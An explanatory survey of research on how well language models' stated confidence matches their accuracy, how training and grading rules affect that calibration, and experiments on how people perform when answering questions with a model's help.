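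Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved by April 2026, mostly those with the shortest deadlines, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. How far ahead people forecast makes a large difference to how well they do. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

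## Measurements of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Forecasting contests require a probability with every answer, but a chatbot usually gives only the answer, so researchers must find a way to measure its confidence. They use three methods, which can give very different results for the same answer.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

One method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. But token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely an answer is to be right. If a model gives 45% to the reply "Paris" and 45% to "The capital is Paris", neither reply looks confident, although the model gives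 90% to the same answer. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have the opposite problem. Once the working has reached "so the answer is B", the model is almost certain to give B as its final answer, even if the working contains a mistake.

Another way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

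The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is text that the model generates, and it need not match the other two measures. A model might answer "1912" in six of ten runs and "1913" in the other four, give the last digit a token probability of 99% in every run, and state 95% confidence.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 American medical exam questions. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old. All of them typically stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, a 2025 review, also reports that token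 probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Models may therefore hold useful information about their reliability that users never see.

Studies also differ in what they call calibration. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes both models and experts as calibrated because they were right more often when they were more confident. That pattern is evidence of discrimination, meaning that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and it would hold even if every confidence figure were 20 points too high.

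Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that the right level of confidence depends on whether a model is asked before or after it attempts a problem. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before an attempt should be 60%. Afterwards, its confidence should be higher if the working is coherent and lower if a step looks doubtful.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This score is proper, meaning that the model does best when its probabilities match real frequencies. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed good calibration after pretraining and noticeably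 worse calibration after the later training that turned the model into an assistant. That later training rewards whole responses, for example those that people prefer, and no longer rewards accurate probabilities.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, measured the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They keep the questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training, which also means that outsiders can't check them.

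Two models had slightly better Brier scores (0.103) than the human baseline (0.105), which came from one volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The 0.002 gap is smaller than the models' variation between runs, so the result is a tie.

Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, the last column of the table gives the score each source would have got if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. Subtracting the actual score from that figure shows how much the source gained by varying its confidence.

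| Source | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

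The top three reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most answers right, but varying its confidence removed only 28% of the error it would have had with constant confidence. The figure was 43% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for the volunteer, who knew less but had a better idea of which answers to doubt. Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence for every answer.

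Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875 (lower is better), the score from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. A model can do worse than this even when its confidence carries some information. Opus 4.1 did, but its score was still better than the 0.220 it would have got by stating the same confidence on every question.

The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial puzzles, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the book words and 28% of the unknowable questions. With 50 questions of each type, that makes 66% overall, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations and were appropriately confident. Flash-Lite did worse than the random guesser on every type, mostly because it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and book words. The better models were underconfident on unknowable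 questions. They stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, perhaps because some of the wrong options were less plausible than intended.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, because Flash-Lite came last despite being one of Google's most recent models in the test. But Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, so the comparison mixes age with size. Within each of Anthropic's two lines, every release improved on the one before: Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Companies have since replaced the models at the top of this table, so the ranking is of less lasting interest than the differences between accuracy and calibration.

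### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Small open models' stated confidence is a much weaker guide to whether their answers are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), collecting ten answers to each of a large set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers received much the same few high values as right ones.

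Qwen3-8B got 59% right across eight maths benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.72. On eight benchmarks of general questions, it got 45% right, with an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.66. AUROC can be above chance even when nearly all the confidence scores are high, because it depends only on their order. A user would have to learn that when this model states 90% confidence, its answer may well be wrong.

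Even after training meant to improve calibration, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Psychologists have long known that people's confidence also falls more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder. Someone who is well calibrated on moderately hard questions will therefore be overconfident on very hard ones and underconfident on easy ones. This makes good calibration on one set of questions weak evidence of good calibration on a harder set.

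### People and chatbots before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In their first study, 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of a week's American football games, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

| | Predictions right | Estimated right | Average gap between the two |
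|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

People were slightly underconfident on average, but individuals' estimates were often far off in both directions. Much of this error was luck, because with about 14 games a week, even someone who knew their long-run accuracy exactly would miss by about 10 percentage points on average. ChatGPT did roughly that well by giving nearly the same estimate every week. Its result is based on nine weeks of answers from a model that is now several generations old.

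The chatbots did worse on other tasks. In one, people and chatbots tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, as in the game Pictionary. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary published by Carnegie Mellon University, that Gemini predicted 10.03 right answers on average and got 0.93. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14.40 right. People also tended to overestimate their scores beforehand, but their estimates became more accurate after the task. The chatbots' estimates did not, and some chatbots became more overconfident.

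Cash and colleagues suggest as an explanation that people can notice how hard they found a task, for instance by how slowly an answer came to mind, whereas chatbots probably have no such experience to draw on. A reasoning model can at least use its written reasoning. Finlay and colleagues trained one such model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On kinds of question it had not trained on, its confidence shifted slightly in the right direction after reasoning, rising by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

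The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and models as having modest discrimination and stating more confidence than their accuracy warrants. That seems a fair reading of the older evidence. For 2026 models, the comparison with people still depends mostly on the single volunteer in ConfidenceBench.

### Grading that rewards guessing

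In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains. Guessing never lowers the score, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

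Their proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model the size of the deduction. If an error costs t/(1−t) points, an answer with probability q of being right earns on average

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. At a cutoff t of 75%, for example, an error costs three points.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point per error (t = 50%) | 3 points per error (t = 75%) |
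|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Abstaining earns zero in every column, so a model should answer all three questions when there is no penalty and only the last when the penalty is three points.

The choice of grading rule can reverse a ranking, as figures in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. A model that always abstained would score zero, so even the newer model guessed too often by this standard. These figures date from 2025 and compare only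 two small models.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model answers, but doesn't by itself help it tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that can't tell at all can only answer everything or abstain from everything. If the penalty is part of training, the model may learn to separate answers above the cutoff from those below it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%.

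Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but this may be an effect of formatting. Only 59% of the model's responses ended with the required answer line before training, and nearly all did afterwards. Among responses that had the line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

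Guo and colleagues then combined the marker with a detector that read the model's internal state, and used both to decide when to search for more evidence. The system flagged 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong, up from 54%. It therefore discriminated better between right and wrong answers, though part of the improvement came from the detector. The researchers trained the detector on the same sort of factual question, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

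### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model can state 100% every time without penalty.

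Finlay and colleagues used this method to train a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on maths problems. Its accuracy on similar problems rose from 76% to 79%, but its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its ECE rose from 0.42 to 0.61. After the same training, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its ECE of 0.94 implies that its stated confidence averaged about 99%.

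The damage was milder in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Correctness-only training slightly improved Qwen3-8B's calibration on maths, lowering its ECE from 0.34 to 0.32, and left its AUROC about the same, but on general questions the ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Both teams found that calibration got worse on questions unlike the training problems. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built around unanswerable questions, that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

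### Training with a proper scoring rule

A natural remedy is to make the reward depend on stated confidence. Guo and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which a right answer with stated confidence p earned 2p − p² and a wrong one earned −p². If the answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1−q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p−q)².

The term (p−q)² is the calibration part of the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The term q² rewards accuracy. Without it, a model could get the highest reward by giving only wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in them. The formula is equivalent to the reward in an earlier method, RLCR, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence.

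On factual questions, this training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. If the model had stated its average accuracy every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.23, so to reach 0.166 it also had to give generally higher confidence to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

A low ECE alone does not show that a model's confidence separates the problems it gets right from those it gets wrong. When Finlay and colleagues trained their larger model to state its confidence only before reasoning, it reached an ECE of 0.023 on maths but an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. It had learned roughly how often it was right, but not on which problems.

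The paper's method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice. It trains the first number to match the model's success rate over many attempts at the problem, and the second to match whether this attempt succeeded. The table compares CALIBER with correctness-only training and an RLCR-style reward. All three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model were trained only on maths problems, so the last three rows show results on kinds of question that were not in their training.

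| Questions | Correctness only: ECE / AUROC | RLCR: ECE / AUROC | CALIBER: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |

On maths, both scoring-rule methods greatly improved calibration and discrimination. These results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. On new kinds of question, calibration still improved a lot but remained poor where the model knew little. On SimpleQA, CALIBER was right only 5% of the time, but its ECE of 0.296 means that its average confidence was still about 35%. The gains in discrimination carried over less reliably.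 They persisted on trivia, but CALIBER's AUROC on GPQA was 0.585, the same as before any of this training.

According to Wang and colleagues, scoring-rule training falls short partly because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, and it adjusts each number's probability in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model is right on 30% of a certain type of question and chooses between stating 90% and stating 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the push towards that number is 0.09 in the units of their formula. If it states 30% only once in fifty answers, the push is 0.007, about 13 times weaker. Models that almost never state low confidence therefore learn to do so very slowly.

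Their solution is to add a training stage before the reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a new confidence figure, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so its average confidence is still 40%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. It learns to state the new figures for all the answers, but to imitate the reasoning of only the right ones.

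For Qwen3-8B, adding this stage before RLCR training changed the results as follows.

| | Maths: ECE / AUROC | General questions: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration training | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| Preparatory stage only | 0.142 / 0.799 | 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

The training problems were all maths, so the general questions again test transfer. On the general questions, the preparatory stage alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Even with both stages, the ECE was about twice as high on general questions as on maths, and most of the gain in discrimination didn't transfer. It is not yet known whether the same training would transfer better in much larger models.

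### Rescaling after the fact

Someone with a record of a model's past answers can also correct its probabilities without changing the model. The best-known method is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999. It converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), multiplies the result by a number a, adds a number b, and converts back to a probability. The values of a and b are those that make the corrected probabilities best fit the recorded outcomes.

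For example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0, 99% becomes 80% and 1% becomes 20%. This is the correction that turned source C into source B in the example of ten claims. Discrimination does not change, because any positive a keeps the answers in the same order.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested Platt scaling, which rescales a forecaster's probabilities, on a system that searches for news and updates its estimate step by step. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index on ForecastBench questions by 0.72 points when the system saw market prices and by 1.48 points when it did not. For a system with an index of 70, a gain of 1.48 would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.081. Murphy found no statistically clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rescaling can only remove calibration error, so it helps little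 when a forecaster is already well calibrated.

Even the modest gains may not hold on new questions. Murphy tested the method on each forecast after fitting a and b to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for other dates. He acknowledges that the results may therefore be optimistic.

The system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a public collection of statistics. A single correction that lowers confidence on Polymarket questions makes the DBnomics errors worse. Murphy therefore tried a version with a separate adjustment for each source, which raised the gains for Kimi K2.5 to 0.98 and 1.80 points. Separate adjustments can improve discrimination across the whole set because they change how forecasts from different sources rank against each other, though the order within each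 source stays the same. They need past results from every source, so they don't help with a new one.

Qwen3-8B was almost equally confident on the easy and hard maths benchmarks, which suggests that a correction fitted to the easy questions would leave it heavily overconfident on the hard ones. Rescaling also cannot make confidence human-aligned where the truth rate falls as the user's own confidence rises, because it changes only the model's confidence scores.

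## Experiments in which people answer with a model's help

How much a model helps depends partly on what users do with its answers, and only experiments with users can measure that. In a typical experiment, one group answers questions with a model's help and another answers without it. Fewer experiments also test the model alone, which is necessary to tell whether participants would have done better by copying its answers.

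### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that measured performance in different ways, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But assisted people did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

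The average of −0.23 combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Another reason is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule.

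Results also depended on the type of task. When participants chose among fixed options, combinations did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When they produced open-ended content such as text or images, combinations did slightly better, though the gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether a claim is true is a choice among fixed options.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older classifiers rather than language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

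| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results comparing assisted with unaided people | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that also include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Assisted people against unaided people | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Assisted people against the better party alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern, with augmentation on average but no synergy. The intervals in the last row overlap, so the table doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. Fewer than one in ten of the newer results include a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest.

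There are other reasons to be cautious about the newer averages. They mix accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which usually appears long after the experiment, so many of the models in it are probably out of date. Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so readers can infer little from an average about any particular use.

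Results may vary partly with whether participants learn the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants got this feedback. The average g for synergy was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in conditions without feedback, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

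The contrast was clearer among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where the average g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help people only if they can learn when to believe it. But the 0.30 average comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so another difference between the studies could explain the contrast.

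### Puzzles with a model that was wrong half the time

Experimenters can separate the effects of right and wrong advice only by controlling when the model is right. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. Participants solved seven puzzles from the cognitive reflection test. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

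Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chat or reject its answer.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Participants without access to the chat got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the model was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

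Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The gap between 93% and 80% shows that participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found no significant difference in how much weight 118 students gave to right and wrong advice on 2,828 multiple-choice questions.

Even so, surrendering to this model did not lower participants' accuracy overall. With right and wrong advice split evenly, the group with the chat would average about 51% correct, compared with 46% for the group without it, because a model that is right half the time is slightly more accurate than these participants were on their own. But the chat raised confidence more than accuracy. Average confidence was 77% with the chat and 65% without, so overconfidence increased from about 20 points to about 26.

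Participants also got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the model would have given them the right answer. They asked the model and then rejected a right answer on only about 4% of puzzles, so most of the 29% came from puzzles on which they never asked. Measuring only how people respond to advice they have read would leave out this kind of under-reliance.

### How accurate the model has to be

Shaw and Nave fixed the model's accuracy at about half, but their results allow an estimate for other levels. If the model is right on a share a of the puzzles, assisted accuracy is

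0.710a + 0.315(1−a) = 0.315 + 0.395a.

This is higher than the unaided score of 0.458 when a is above 36%. When a is above 52%, it is lower than a, which is the score from copying every answer.

| Model's accuracy | Unaided people | People with the chat | Copying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| 45% | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| 60% | 46% | 55% | 60% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

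The chat therefore helps these participants even when the model is somewhat less accurate than they are. When the model's accuracy is between 36% and 52%, there is synergy, meaning that participants using the chat do better than either they or the model would alone. Above 52%, the chat still helps them, but they would do better by copying the model's answers. With a model that is right on 90% of the puzzles, they would score 23 points lower than the model.

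Most of that shortfall comes from participants not opening the chat. If they opened it every time and responded to its answers as before, they would score at most 85% with the same model, which is 5 points below the model's own score. They would do worse than the model if its accuracy were above about 73%, and that threshold would be lower if they sometimes rejected wrong advice but then chose another wrong answer.

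The thresholds are estimates from one experiment. If the three accuracy figures are treated as independent, sampling error puts the lower threshold between about 26% and 46% and the upper one between about 48% and 56%. Both thresholds also depend on the kind of error the model makes. When Shaw and Nave's model was wrong, it always gave the tempting answer, which many participants would have given anyway. People might spot a less tempting mistake more easily.

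The calculation also assumes that users behave the same way whatever the model's accuracy. That is reasonable for participants who never learn which answers were right, because they can hardly tell a 50% model from a 90% one. Over months of use, people may come to trust a good model more and a bad one less. The assisted scores in the table would then be too low for both accurate and poor models, because users would ask the good model more often and ignore the bad one.

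### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Accuracy with the chat, which was again right about half the time, fell from 52% to 39%. The model added about five or six points with or without the time limit, but time pressure made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Across all three experiments, participants who asked the chat and received a wrong answer replaced it with the right one about 20% of the time, but only 6% when they had a time limit.

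The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested money and feedback as a remedy. Some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92% against 88%. The combination of money and feedback therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

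Money and feedback improved accuracy more without the chat than with it. On the one puzzle that each participant had to solve without the chat, accuracy was 64% with money and feedback and 42% without them. With the chat, it was 63% and 50%. So a model that was right on about half the puzzles didn't help people who were motivated by money and feedback. By the same calculation as before, it would have had to be right on about 53% of the puzzles to help them, and if it had been right on more than about 71%, they would have done better to copy its answers.

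Shaw and Nave introduced money and feedback together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one made the difference. Participants at home were told not to use outside help, but those who earned money for right answers had a reason to use it anyway, which could have raised their unaided scores. Even with money and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

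### Film questions and "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but outside the laboratory people can decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined how a model affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

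The researchers wanted advice that was nearly always wrong, so they chose details that people seldom write about online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that usually invented an answer. After the first experiment, they showed participants recorded wrong answers from this model instead of querying it live.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", second experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Right answers, no money at stake, pooled | 27.5% | 9.2% |
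| Average confidence out of 100, no money at stake, third experiment | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| "I don't know", money at stake, fourth experiment | 41% | 8% |
| Right answers, money at stake, fourth experiment | 27% | 16% |

The figures in the first three rows come from different groups of participants, although The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents them as one result. The drop from 44% to 3% is also the largest of the five. In the third experiment, which asked for a confidence rating after every question, only 17% of answers without AI were "I don't know", perhaps because the rating encouraged people to guess.

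In every experiment, participants with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the third experiment, unaided participants' average confidence was close to their accuracy of 28%, while the average confidence of participants with AI was about 66 points higher than their accuracy. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where advice appeared without participants asking for it.

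In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that these stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken the effect. The stakes increased "I don't know" answers modestly, by about as much with AI as without it. They also led participants to get more answers right and, where consulting the AI was optional, to consult it less often.

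Participants with AI also lost more money when they stopped saying "I don't know". In the fourth experiment, unaided participants got 27% of questions right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing about half a cent per question. Participants with AI got 76% wrong and lost about 6 cents per question, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that is almost always wrong so that they could rule out sensible delegation as the reason participants followed it. They say they were not estimating how accurate AI assistants are. They also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were frequently right on the others. Many participants would probably have gained from using those models.

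How accurate such a model would have to be depends on how much errors cost. Suppose that participants with money at stake got 90% of the answers right when the model was right, and behaved as in the fourth experiment when it was wrong. They would get more answers right than unaided participants if the model was right on at least 15% of the questions, but they would earn more money only if it was right on at least about 39%. People who know little about a subject can therefore get more answers right with quite a poor model and still be worse off for using it if errors are costly.

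The 39% figure is based on the assumption that a better model would not change how people treat its wrong answers. Nobody has tested how often people say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. It would be reasonable for them to say it less often, but doing so would still cause errors on the questions the model can't answer.

### Verdicts on news headlines

Advice can mislead even when it isn't wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts on the true ones were usually uncertain. Overall, its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by people did.

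The average hid harm in both directions. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them. The second reaction was not foolish, because the model gave an unsure verdict on most true headlines and very few false ones, which made its uncertainty evidence that a headline was true. Someone who knew this record could have learned a good deal from an "unsure" verdict, but the participants did not have it.

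Some participants could choose whether to see the verdicts. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines and more willing to share both true and false ones. People who choose to look may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that looking caused the difference. The model was an early version of ChatGPT. A newer one that also judged most true headlines correctly would pass on fewer errors, though people might still misinterpret an unsure verdict.

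### Medical questions from the public

In these experiments, everyone with a given question received an answer to it, but outside the laboratory users have to describe the problem themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors, then named conditions that could explain it and decided what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

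When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right course of action about 56% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

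The Oxford Internet Institute attributes this to a two-way breakdown in communication. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. The model's replies frequently mixed good and poor recommendations, which, according to the University of Oxford, made it hard to identify the best one.

The break-even calculation treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but in this trial it depended on what the user typed. A model that recognises a condition 95% of the time from a doctor's description may do so much less often when a patient leaves out a symptom. The model's exam score then overstates how often users see a right answer, and a low score on the users' final answers doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected one.

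The control group could search the web, so the result shows that the models were no better than what people already do. They may still be better than unaided judgement. The models date from 2024, and a model that asked more follow-up questions might close part of the gap. Full exam-style descriptions are also an unusually favourable test for a model, because the doctors who wrote them had already selected the details that matter.

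### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting has produced a more favourable result. *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a 2024 paper by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who could talk to a GPT-4-class assistant as much as they liked while forecasting were between 24% and 28% more accurate than a control group, which had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

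The researchers built two versions of the assistant. They told one to follow the methods of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. Both improved accuracy by similar amounts. When the researchers left out one question with extreme results, the superforecasting version improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, but they made this comparison only after seeing the data.

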